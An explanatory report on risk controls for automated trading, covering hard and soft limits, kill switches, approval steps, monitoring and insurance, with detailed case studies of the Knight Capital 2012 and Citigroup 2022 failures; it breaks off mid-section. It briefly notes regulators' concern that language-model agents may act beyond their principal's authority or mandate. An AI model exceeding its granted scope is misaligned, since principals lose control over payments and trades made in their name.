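# Monitoring, human approval and insurance as controls on automated trading and contracting

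## What the controls are and where they act

In automated trading and contracting, software places orders, makes payments or concludes contracts without a person deciding each one. The software is an *automated agent*, and the person or firm it acts for is the *principal*. Automated agents include fixed-rule programs, which stock markets have had for decades, and *language-model agents*, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) picks each action and carries it out through software tools. Principals try to keep their agents acting as intended by monitoring them in real time, with automatic limits, and by making them wait for a person's approval at certain points. When these measures fail, insurance can pay for some of the damage.

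Under EU law, securities trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order. Software that only routes orders to an exchange does not count. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, describes professional trading without algorithms as the exception now. Agents built on language models are newer than trading algorithms. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists among the risks of AI agents that they may act without human approval or beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority".

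### From intention to exchange

Suppose an investment firm wants to own another $6 million of a company's shares by the close of trading. It may already have given its software a *mandate*, a record of what an agent may buy, sell or pay and within what limits, such as listed shares only and no more than $10 million a day. A trader enters the instruction to buy the $6 million of shares. This full instruction is the *parent order*, and $6 million is its *notional value*, the total face value before any profit or loss. Sending the whole order at once would push the price up, so an algorithm splits it into three hundred *child orders* of $20,000 each and releases them over the day.

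An *approval step* is a point at which an automated process waits for a person to authorise the next action. It can be placed at several points in this path. Many firms put one at the launch of a new algorithm, well before its first order. Some put another just before orders are sent, so that a trader must authorise them one at a time or in batches.

*Pre-trade controls* are automatic checks that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, lists those required in the EU, and the UK kept the text. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and limits on the value and volume of an order and on the number of messages sent to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated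 executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

American brokers work under a similar rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). With limited exceptions, the broker with access to the exchange must manage the controls itself. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that the controls must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Orders typed by a person need the automated checks too. Manual checks are enough only when no electronic system handles the order before it trades.

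A *hard limit* blocks an order, and the person placing the order cannot override the block. A *soft limit* produces a warning that the person can override. Regulators in the UK and the EU call these hard blocks and soft blocks. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it or if a trader can get round it by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft limits, it recommends that overriding take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance adds that staff should record why they released an order and that a supervisor should later review the reasons. These precautions matter because people can ignore warnings. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader overrode warnings and confirmed a mistaken sale.

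Even a hard limit can be overridden with human approval, though not by the trader who wants the order. Under RTS 6, a firm may still submit a blocked order, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, once its risk management function has verified the order and a designated individual has authorised it.

Almost any limit on order size will let through a $20,000 child order, even if it is the ten-thousandth from an algorithm stuck in a loop. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order and each child order, and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order.

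*Real-time monitoring* begins once child orders reach the exchange. People, software or both watch orders, positions and alerts while trading continues. RTS 6 requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but the human response need only come "as soon as possible". Most of the delay in a real incident is likely to come from that response.

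The most drastic response is the *kill switch*, a function that cancels a system's outstanding orders and stops it sending more. It must do both because an algorithm that keeps running can replace orders as fast as the firm cancels them. RTS 6 uses "kill functionality" only for the cancelling, which ESMA (2017) describes as an emergency power to withdraw any or all outstanding orders from any or all trading venues. The power to shut down the algorithm is listed separately, under business continuity. Neither power reverses completed trades, so a firm that buys shares by mistake owns them and must sell them at whatever price the market offers. Monitoring works as a control only if staff can also stop the system, and at Knight Capital in 2012 they could not stop the orders.

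Firms also reconcile their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time where those parties supply live data. This is a useful backstop because the outside records do not come from the system that may be at fault.

Insurance is the last of the three controls. A *first-party loss* falls on the insured firm, such as when it sells its unwanted shares for less than it paid. A *third-party loss* is what others claim from the firm. If the firm had been trading for a client, the client might claim that the service was faulty. *Errors and omissions insurance* covers such claims.

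### Errors, unauthorised conduct and bad trades

An error occurs when the system does something nobody wanted, such as reading an extra zero or continuing to buy after the parent order is complete. Unauthorised conduct occurs when the system or an employee exceeds the authority given. A bad but authorised trade is one that the firm meant to make, had the authority to make and executed properly, but that lost money because the price fell. None of these controls is meant to prevent bad authorised trades, because reliably predicting which trades will lose money is a matter for trading strategy.

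Bank regulators make much the same distinctions. The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, puts unauthorised transactions under internal fraud and puts data-entry errors and "model / system misoperation" under execution and process management. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) uses finer categories. It puts "fat finger" losses (typing mistakes) under processing and rogue trading under internal fraud, and separates a flawed model from a sound model implemented wrongly. Neither list has a heading for an authorised, properly executed trade that lost money.

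These headings suit employees better than software. In both texts, internal fraud requires acts of a type intended to defraud. A language-model agent can pay a supplier outside its mandate without anyone intending fraud, and a bank would probably record the loss as a model or processing failure. Bank statistics on unauthorised conduct may therefore miss the cases that matter for such agents.

An agent can also stay within its written mandate and still do something the principal never wanted, such as buying $6 million of the wrong company's shares. A limit that only enforces the mandate will not prevent this kind of error.

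### A rough model of the loss

For errors that build up over time, a simple product gives the order of magnitude:

*loss ≈ r × t × c*

Here *r* is the unwanted exposure that builds up per minute, in dollars of notional value; *t* is the number of minutes needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop it; and *c* is the cost of unwinding each dollar of exposure. Multiplying by *p*, the chance that the error gets released at all, gives the expected loss:

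*expected loss ≈ p × r × t × c*

Suppose that a faulty update makes the invented firm's algorithm stop counting completed purchases correctly, so that it carries on after reaching $6 million and buys unwanted shares at $2 million a minute. Staff take three minutes to notice, five to agree that this is a fault and two to stop it. The firm then holds $20 million of unwanted shares and loses 1.5 cents per dollar, or $300,000, when it sells them. If the chance of releasing such a fault is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is $6,000 a year. Each line below changes only one thing.

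| Change | Term affected | Loss if the error happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| Approval step stops half of faulty updates | *p* falls to 1% | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| Hard limit on total child orders, 10% above the parent | *r × t* cannot exceed $600,000 | $9,000 | $180 |
| Alert that sets off the kill switch automatically | *t* falls to 1 minute | $30,000 | $600 |
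| Insurance for losses above $50,000 | none | $300,000, of which the insurer pays $250,000 | $6,000, of which the insurer bears $5,000 |

The hard limit does best here because it acts eighteen seconds after the unwanted buying begins, long before anyone notices. But the figure assumes the limit keeps its own count. If it reads the same broken counter as the algorithm, it never trips and the loss is $300,000 again. This is a good reason to run the check outside the algorithm. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reports that many firms run it on an internal server, which stops orders that breach the limit from leaving the firm's gateway.

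An approval step on every child order would reduce *r* as well as *p*, because a person can release only a limited number of orders a minute. The firm would also lose most of the speed it sought by automating.

Insurance changes none of the four terms directly. It transfers $250,000 of the loss to an insurer, which must charge more than $5,000 a year on average to stay in business. The firm loses a little money on average in exchange for avoiding a rare large bill. Insurance could reduce the loss only indirectly, for instance if the insurer made better controls a condition of cover.

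The model is crude because it treats *c* and *r* as constant. The cost *c* rises with the size of the position because large positions are harder to sell, so doubling the delay will often more than double the loss. The value of *r* may also change, since SEC staff warn that errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound" and spread from one firm's systems to others. When a single oversized order trades at once, monitoring has almost no *t* to shorten. The exposure is the size of the order, and only the controls before release can reduce it.

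### What would count as evidence

The benefit of a control is the loss that would have happened without it minus the loss that did happen. Nobody can observe the first loss, so it has to be estimated from other evidence.

The cleanest evidence of a control's effect comes from an experiment that runs the same tasks with and without the control, assigned at random. Researchers can do this with language-model agents in a simulated market, although people may supervise the agents less carefully when the money is simulated. On live markets it is nearly impossible, because a firm that switched off its hard limits on random days would break the rules described above. Those rules also undermine the next best method, which is to compare similar firms with and without a control. Where every firm must have price collars, there is no group without them, and firms that set tighter limits than their rivals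 probably differ from them in other ways too.

That leaves incident reports. If a report lists the orders minute by minute, one can add a missing limit and recompute the loss, much as in the table. The result is fairly reliable for a hard limit, because the calculation is mostly arithmetic. It is much less reliable for an approval step, because one has to guess whether a busy person would have rejected the orders.

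The existence of a control is weak evidence that it works. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* reports that one firm set its internal limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective", and that the SEC alleged at least fifteen market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers. These counts are better evidence, but they don't measure money saved, because some of the blocked orders were good ones. A count of zero could mean that the desk was careful or that the limit was too high to reach.

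Better data exist, but most are not public. Under the Basel Committee's standard, large banks record each operational loss of €20,000 or more (supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000), along with its causes, the dates it began and was discovered, and any recoveries. Insurance payments count as recoveries only once the bank has received them, so the records separate the size of a loss from who paid for it. With enough such records, one could estimate detection times, at least in days, and see which failures cost most. But banks keep them to calculate capital and to show supervisors. Some also report losses to ORX, an industry consortium. Anyone can download ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* for free, but not the loss data.

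The records also overrepresent cases where controls failed, because they omit mistakes that a control stops before any money is lost. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, banks must also leave out losses that they fully recover within five working days. If a bank sends a mistaken payment on Monday and has the money back by Thursday, the loss data will not include the event, even though somebody noticed the mistake in time.

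Near misses would fill the gap if firms reported them, but public studies are rare. *Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018) analysed one thousand from a single trading organisation. Slips and lapses accounted for 52 per cent, and problems in how people interacted with their screens for 21 per cent. Whatever the cause, staff most often caught the error through awareness of the situation and teamwork, which the paper describes as a "last line" of defence. This is some support for keeping people in the path of an order. But the sample excludes errors that got through, so it cannot be used to work out how often people catch them.

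## Knight Capital, 2012: monitoring that could not stop the orders

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes the software made more than 4 million trades, almost all of them unwanted, and Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. Senior staff saw those positions growing as soon as the market opened, but they had no automatic limit that would stop the orders and no instructions for stopping them by hand.

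The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm, describes the events almost step by step. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012 Knight was preparing it for the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange planned to start on 1 August.

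Knight wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code would handle an order. A flag set to "yes" would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

By then Power Peg was dangerous to start, because it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. When Knight had used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once that order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, which nobody retested after the move. The change did no harm for seven years because no order used Power Peg.

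Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. Installing in stages normally exposes a fault on a few servers before it reaches the rest. It probably could not do so here, because the exchange's scheme had not yet begun and few if any orders would have carried the flag before 1 August.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That was about 19,000 trades for each customer order and 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would have let nearly all of them through.

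At the end Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. Many of the sales also broke short-selling rules, because Knight marked them as ordinary sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares.

FINRA (2026) fined Barclays $140,000 in April 2026 after its staff had reused dormant trading accounts without removing the coding that identified them as market-making accounts. Market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell all day, are exempt from having to find shares to borrow before they sell short, and Barclays wrongly relied on that exemption. The case involved no uncontrolled orders, but its cause resembles Knight's, because both firms reused something old without removing its old meaning.

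### Would a second technician have caught it?

Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation. It had no written installation procedures for SMARS, though other groups at the firm had written procedures. The SEC judged that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

Of the controls that might have helped Knight, a two-person check of the installation is the most convincing. It is an approval step before the software runs, and it lowers *p*, the chance that the error gets released. It is also easy to do. The checker would only have had to see whether each of eight servers had the new code, whereas someone approving a large order has to judge, often in a hurry, whether the trader meant it.

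A second technician would also have missed the eighth server if he or she had worked from the same incomplete list as the first. A program that compares the files on every server would be more reliable. Knight had neither kind of check, and either would have cost very little compared with the loss.

### Warnings without consequences

The first warnings came at around 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending automatic emails about orders Knight had received for trading before the official open at 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and listed the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the open.

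The SEC believes that a procedure making these emails part of Knight's monitoring could also have prevented the event. That is plausible, but less certain than the case for the double-check. The reader would have needed to know that Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier and to wonder why its name was in an email from the router. To anyone else, "disabled" might have sounded reassuring. Such a message works as an alert only if someone has the job of reading it and knows what to do next.

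Once trading began, Knight's systems did little to stop the orders. Its controls against erroneous orders were in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally, all of which handled orders before they reached the router, SMARS. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 parent orders were complete, but it did not pass that information to SMARS.

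A check at the router's exit could have used that record for comparison. The SEC describes the parent orders only as small. If they averaged 1,000 shares and the check allowed a 10 per cent overrun, it would have blocked further orders after about 21,000 unwanted shares, whereas SMARS actually traded 397 million. The parent orders would have to be hundreds of times larger for the check to have prevented much less of the trading.

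SMARS had a price limit that stopped a parent order and its child orders from trading more than 9.5 per cent away from the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. But the limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have helped only modestly, because it would have acted after prices had moved a long way. Prices moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 of the 154 stocks.

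Knight's staff could see that something was wrong. At the open, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, a holding account for several kinds of position, including trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. Power Peg was producing thousands of these unmatched trades.

Knight's staff were watching through PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display account limits, so a viewer had to know an account's limit to realise that the account had exceeded it. During heavy trading, its reports ran late and became inaccurate. The 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

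The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts long and short positions together, but Knight had not linked this limit to any control that could block orders. The firm also had no overall capital threshold that triggered an automatic stop, although the SEC notes that Knight automatically shuts down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceed their profit-and-loss limits.

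Staff noticed the problem quickly, but spent nearly all of the 45-minute delay (*t* in the rough model) trying to work out what was happening while the orders kept going out. Faster alerts, such as the five-second ones that European rules now require, would therefore have saved little time after the open.

### Why removing the new code made matters worse

Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to many software faults, because the previous version usually worked the day before.

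Knight had restored the previous version of SMARS on the seven servers, but that version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag. Incoming orders now carried it. Power Peg was still present on those servers, and without the new code to respond to the flag, the orders started Power Peg there too. To go back safely, Knight would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders or stop accepting those orders.

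This defect would have existed even if the technician had updated all eight servers. If Knight had then removed the new code during trading for some other reason, all eight would presumably have started Power Peg. The double-check would have prevented that morning's events but left the defect in place. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have removed the defect permanently, as would retesting in 2005, if Knight had acted on the result.

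Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, so staff did not need to diagnose the fault first. But Knight had no procedures for such incidents, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The lack of guidance matters because SMARS usually accounted for at least 1 per cent of trading in listed American shares, and a technician who disconnected it over a false alarm would have interrupted a great many customers' orders. Without a rule made in advance, people understandably look for the fault first. While Knight's staff searched for it that morning, the firm lost about $10 million a minute on average.

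### How quickly a limit would have acted

Knight's long and short positions added up to $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million a minute over 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. This rate is *r* in the rough model, and it is about seventy times that of the invented firm in the earlier example. The cost of unwinding, *c*, was about 6.9 cents per dollar ($460 million divided by $6.65 billion).

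At that pace the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in 0.8 seconds. If Knight had tied the limit to order entry, SMARS would have had to stop almost at once. The actual stop would have taken longer, because the trades would have had to register in the account, the block would have had to reach the router, and the exchanges would have had to cancel orders they had already received. The length of this delay on Knight's systems is unknown, so the table shows results for several possible delays.

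| Time from first unwanted trade to complete stop | Unwanted position | Loss at 6.9 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A person with a kill switch and permission to use it could have stopped the orders in five minutes, and even that would have avoided almost nine-tenths of the loss.

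These figures assume an even pace, but the true pace is not public. It may have been slower at first, when only one server was running Power Peg, or faster, because the opening minutes are often busy. Even if it began at a hundredth of the average pace, the limit would have tripped within a minute and a half. If it began much faster than average, the five-minute stop would have saved less than the table shows.

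The figures also use the net position in each stock at the end. This leaves out shares that Knight bought and then sold again, so SMARS was trading more dollars per second than the estimate implies. Knight's own orders were also moving prices. In the 37 stocks that moved by more than 10 per cent, its trades made up over half the volume. The constant 6.9 cents therefore probably overstates the losses in the upper rows, where the positions are much smaller.

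A hard limit of $2 million may have been too low. The account held several kinds of position, and if ordinary business often took it past $2 million, a block would have kept interrupting good orders until somebody raised the limit. But even a hard limit of $100 million would have blocked further orders after about 41 seconds.

### A rule that Knight believed it met

American law already required most of the controls Knight lacked. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011 and the rest from the end of November 2011. Its general standard requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access.

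Knight's limits were not connected to order entry, so they could not enforce the credit and capital thresholds that the rule requires. The rule also requires checks for erroneous orders by price and size, either one order at a time or "over a short period of time". Checks over a short period matter for a fault like Power Peg's, which repeated normal-looking orders.

The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and to review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule. These requirements are meant to make senior management responsible for finding gaps.

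Knight did all of this in some form. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department discussed the firm's controls with the business and technology units, and they concluded that Knight complied. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. Neither they nor later reviewers considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or merely to note that they existed.

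The written description was also incomplete. It at first left out Knight's Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. Until July 2012 it also left out a desk that acted as a lead market maker, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The SEC treated this as a violation, because having processes is not the same as having controls that comply. It accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive thought he was certifying compliance, but a correctly worded certificate would have been false. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to check the wording of their own certificates. That was sound legal advice, but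 better wording would not have saved Knight any money.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier incident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, its market-making desk kept using test data, and on Monday morning its software generated quotes from that data. Knight then restricted that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

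The rule called for an automatic capital threshold, and a firm that had followed it would have lost far less. Knight does not seem to have ignored the rule cynically. Its reviewers asked whether the controls they had were working, but apparently nobody asked what would happen if the router went wrong. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty and required an outside consultant to review the controls. The penalty was under 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so the firm had much stronger reasons than fear of the regulator to prevent such an error. A larger fine would not obviously have led its reviewers to consider a router failure.

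Knight lost its own money, so the loss was first-party. Brokers must hold a minimum amount of capital to stay in business, and the loss left Knight with what the SEC calls "significant net capital problems". In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

### Enforcement since Knight

Exchanges brought cases under the rule before and soon after Knight's failure. WilmerHale lists a Nasdaq action against Jefferies in December 2011 and a Chicago Board Options Exchange action against Woodmere Trading in September 2012. Later cases have often involved firms that had limits but set them too loosely.

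Merrill Lynch, the broker described earlier, is the best-known example. Its limits could block orders, unlike the limit on Knight's 33 Account, but they were too high to block erroneous orders that caused sudden price swings, including falls of 99 per cent. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in one thinly traded stock. It paid the SEC $12.5 million, which Fortune (2016) reported as a record under the rule, and related fines from exchanges brought the total to $15.5 million.

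The same fault was still turning up in 2026. TD Securities agreed to pay $85,000 over controls that it had largely inherited from Cowen, a broker it had absorbed. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* dates the failings from November 2021 to April 2026. Until July 2025 the firm also had no proper system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft limits. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that one control blocked an order only if it exceeded 500 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, so an order for four times a normal day's volume would have passed. The firm later cut the threshold to 30 per cent.

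Cowen had already settled with four regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the same volume control and override reviews. It told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but Nasdaq Texas found that it had not fixed them. Like Knight's certificate, Cowen's written assurance was unreliable, but it looks less innocent.

Faulty code can also make a limit fail for some orders while it works for others. FINRA (2026) found that a coding problem at the broker Instinet let clients exceed their total credit limit when an Instinet trader manually directed an order to a trading venue and included instructions for allocating it between accounts. Instinet also had too few staff to review thousands of surveillance alerts on time. It settled for $1.2 million in February 2026, but the settlement also covered weak surveillance for market manipulation, so the fine was not for the credit-limit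 failure alone.

SogoTrade, a small online broker, carried out no annual review and completed no chief executive's certification from January 2018 to December 2024, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations*. FINRA fined it $75,000.

It is hard to judge from these cases how much the rule has prevented, because an order blocked by a good limit does not lead to a settlement. The published accounts of the 2026 cases mention no large trading losses. The rule may be part of the reason, but the firms may also have been lucky, since a loose limit causes no losses until a bad order arrives.

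FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists unreasonable thresholds and undocumented annual reviews among its current findings. It also criticises firms for relying on several separate control systems without considering the total, and for using vendors' controls that they do not understand. It recommends testing whether hard limits actually trigger. Knight might have passed such a test, since its reviewers did confirm that its existing controls worked, but testing those controls could not reveal that another was missing. FINRA's advice to test different scenarios is closer to what Knight needed. Anyone who asked what would happen if SMARS kept repeating an order would have found that no control after the router could stop it.

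## Citigroup, 2022: warnings overridden and a mistaken sale confirmed

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion of them. Unlike Knight's risk monitor, Citigroup's order system could block orders, and its hard limits cancelled more than half of this one by value. The trader overrode the warnings about the rest and confirmed the sale. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in about 14 minutes and lost $48 million.

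Two UK regulators fined the firm and published their findings. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the day of the mistaken sale. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and the largest investment firms, and its *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier warnings.

### A figure in the wrong field

The trader's desk sells clients derivatives that track share prices. When a client's trade leaves the desk exposed to the market, it hedges by trading shares in the opposite direction. That morning a client asked to sell futures on the MSCI World index. Citigroup would lose money on that trade if shares fell, so the trader set out to sell a basket of European shares as the first part of a hedge.

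It was a public holiday in the UK. The spreadsheet tool for constructing baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE. PTE users can enter the size of a basket either as a notional value in dollars or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was more than seven thousand times too large.

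The trader then checked the size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, remarks that a minus sign is easy to overlook, and on a sale it may not have looked odd. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. An empty field would have been safer, because the figure looked like independent confirmation when it was only the trader's own entry with a minus sign in front.

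### 711 warnings and one confirmation

At 08:56, PTE opened a window containing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The full list ran to 40 screenfuls. It mixed 65 hard-limit notices with hundreds of soft warnings, most of which concerned orders worth more than $50 million or orders for more than 30 per cent of the shares normally traded in a day.

PTE also had a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket. The warning for that limit should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and did not give the basket's total value, which Citigroup calls "Wave notional". Because of the missing price, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

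The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling down. PTE then displayed a final confirmation with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The total value was correct and was not hidden in a long list. The trader clicked "OK", although the value was about 3,400 times the intended sale.

The orders went to CitiSmart, the system that runs Citigroup's trading algorithms. The trader had picked an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with each stock's usual trading volume.

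| Time | Event | Stock orders | Notional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:54–08:56 | Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| 08:56 | Hard limits in PTE cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| 08:56 | Trader overrides the soft limits and confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| 08:56 | CitiSmart rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| 08:56:40 | Algorithm begins to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
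| 08:56–09:10 | CitiSmart suspends orders that have begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| 09:10:30 | Trader cancels the orders still running | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Total sold | Shares sold on exchanges in 13 countries | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

### What each layer stopped

The value of the blocked orders overstates the losses that the automatic controls prevented. The FCA says that the controls blocked $255 billion before the algorithm started, and Linklaters puts the share that automated systems blocked at 95 per cent. But the $255 billion includes the seven orders that CitiSmart rejected because of missing data or closed markets, rather than their size. Nobody could have sold $444 billion of European shares in a day, so most of the blocked value would never have turned into a loss.

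The hard limits worked only because the error was so large. They blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single stock, and $2 billion was 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader intended to sell. An error a tenth of the size would have produced a $44 billion basket with an average order of about $127 million, and few of those orders would have reached the limit.

The soft limits and the confirmation screen stopped nothing. Four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 orders after they had begun to trade, mostly because the algorithm was sending orders too fast rather than because the orders exceeded a sensible size limit.

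A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the suspensions saved. If the whole $1.4 billion came from the 42 orders that were never suspended, which were worth about $26 billion at the start, the algorithm sold about 5 per cent of them before the trader cancelled. At the same pace it would have sold about $10 billion of the full $189 billion. Citigroup lost 3.4 cents for each dollar of shares it sold, so selling $10 billion would have lost it about $350 million. The true saving is smaller because some of the $1.4 billion came from orders that CitiSmart later suspended, but heavier selling would also have pushed prices down further and raised the loss per dollar sold.

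The algorithm's slow schedule also limited the damage, although nobody had chosen it as a safeguard. Before the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of the value it had received. If the trader had asked for immediate execution, there might have been no time to notice the mistake.

### Would the missing limits have worked?

Both regulators gave most weight to the London desk's lack of a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA says that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached CitiSmart.

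That is very probably right, but the missing price feed raises a doubt that neither regulator discusses. PTE could not calculate a total for the soft limit on the basket. A hard limit that relied on the same calculation might have failed, depending on whether PTE treated an unknown total as a breach. It would probably have worked, though. The soft limit triggered even without a total, and moments later PTE displayed the total of the remaining orders on the confirmation screen. PTE had also compared the value of each stock order with the limits of $50 million and $2 billion, so it had the figures it needed to calculate a total for a hard limit.

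A $4 billion limit would still allow a mistaken basket of $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup actually sold. It would also allow the same typing error on a cheaper index, since 58 million units at $50 each come to $2.9 billion.

A hard limit of $100 million could have blocked a genuine hedge at Citigroup, because the client's trade that morning gave the desk an exposure of more than $1 billion. A hard limit has to allow the largest order the desk might really want. Soft limits are useful for orders between that size and an ordinary one, because somebody has to judge whether the trader means them.

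A limit relative to normal trading volume helps narrow the gap because it adjusts to each stock. The London desk had a hard limit of 95 per cent of average daily volume for orders sent straight to exchanges, but not for orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this limit would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

The regulators' claim about CitiSmart's price limit is weaker. The limit suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup set the limit at 5 per cent in 2015 and raised it to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the start of the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. The increase was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 15 per cent, the limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

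The PRA believes that a 5 per cent limit would have reduced the sales "significantly". The FCA says only that it would have reduced them, and neither gives an estimate. An index of large European companies outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. A stock that fell only as much as the index would not have reached the limit, so the limit would have helped mainly with the stocks that fell furthest. Like Knight's price limit, it also acts only after the price has moved.

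Within eleven days, by 13 May, Citigroup had cut the limit on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million, restored the 5 per cent price limit, and added hard limits on the total value of a basket and on its orders relative to trading volume. The speed suggests that neither cost nor technical difficulty explains why London went nine years without New York's limit.

### Two teams that missed the alerts

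The desk that normally monitored algorithmic orders from Citigroup's own traders had nobody at work that morning. It was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, it handed its duties to another desk because of scheduled leave. The covering desk usually looked after clients' orders and did not normally monitor suspensions of orders from Citigroup's own desks.

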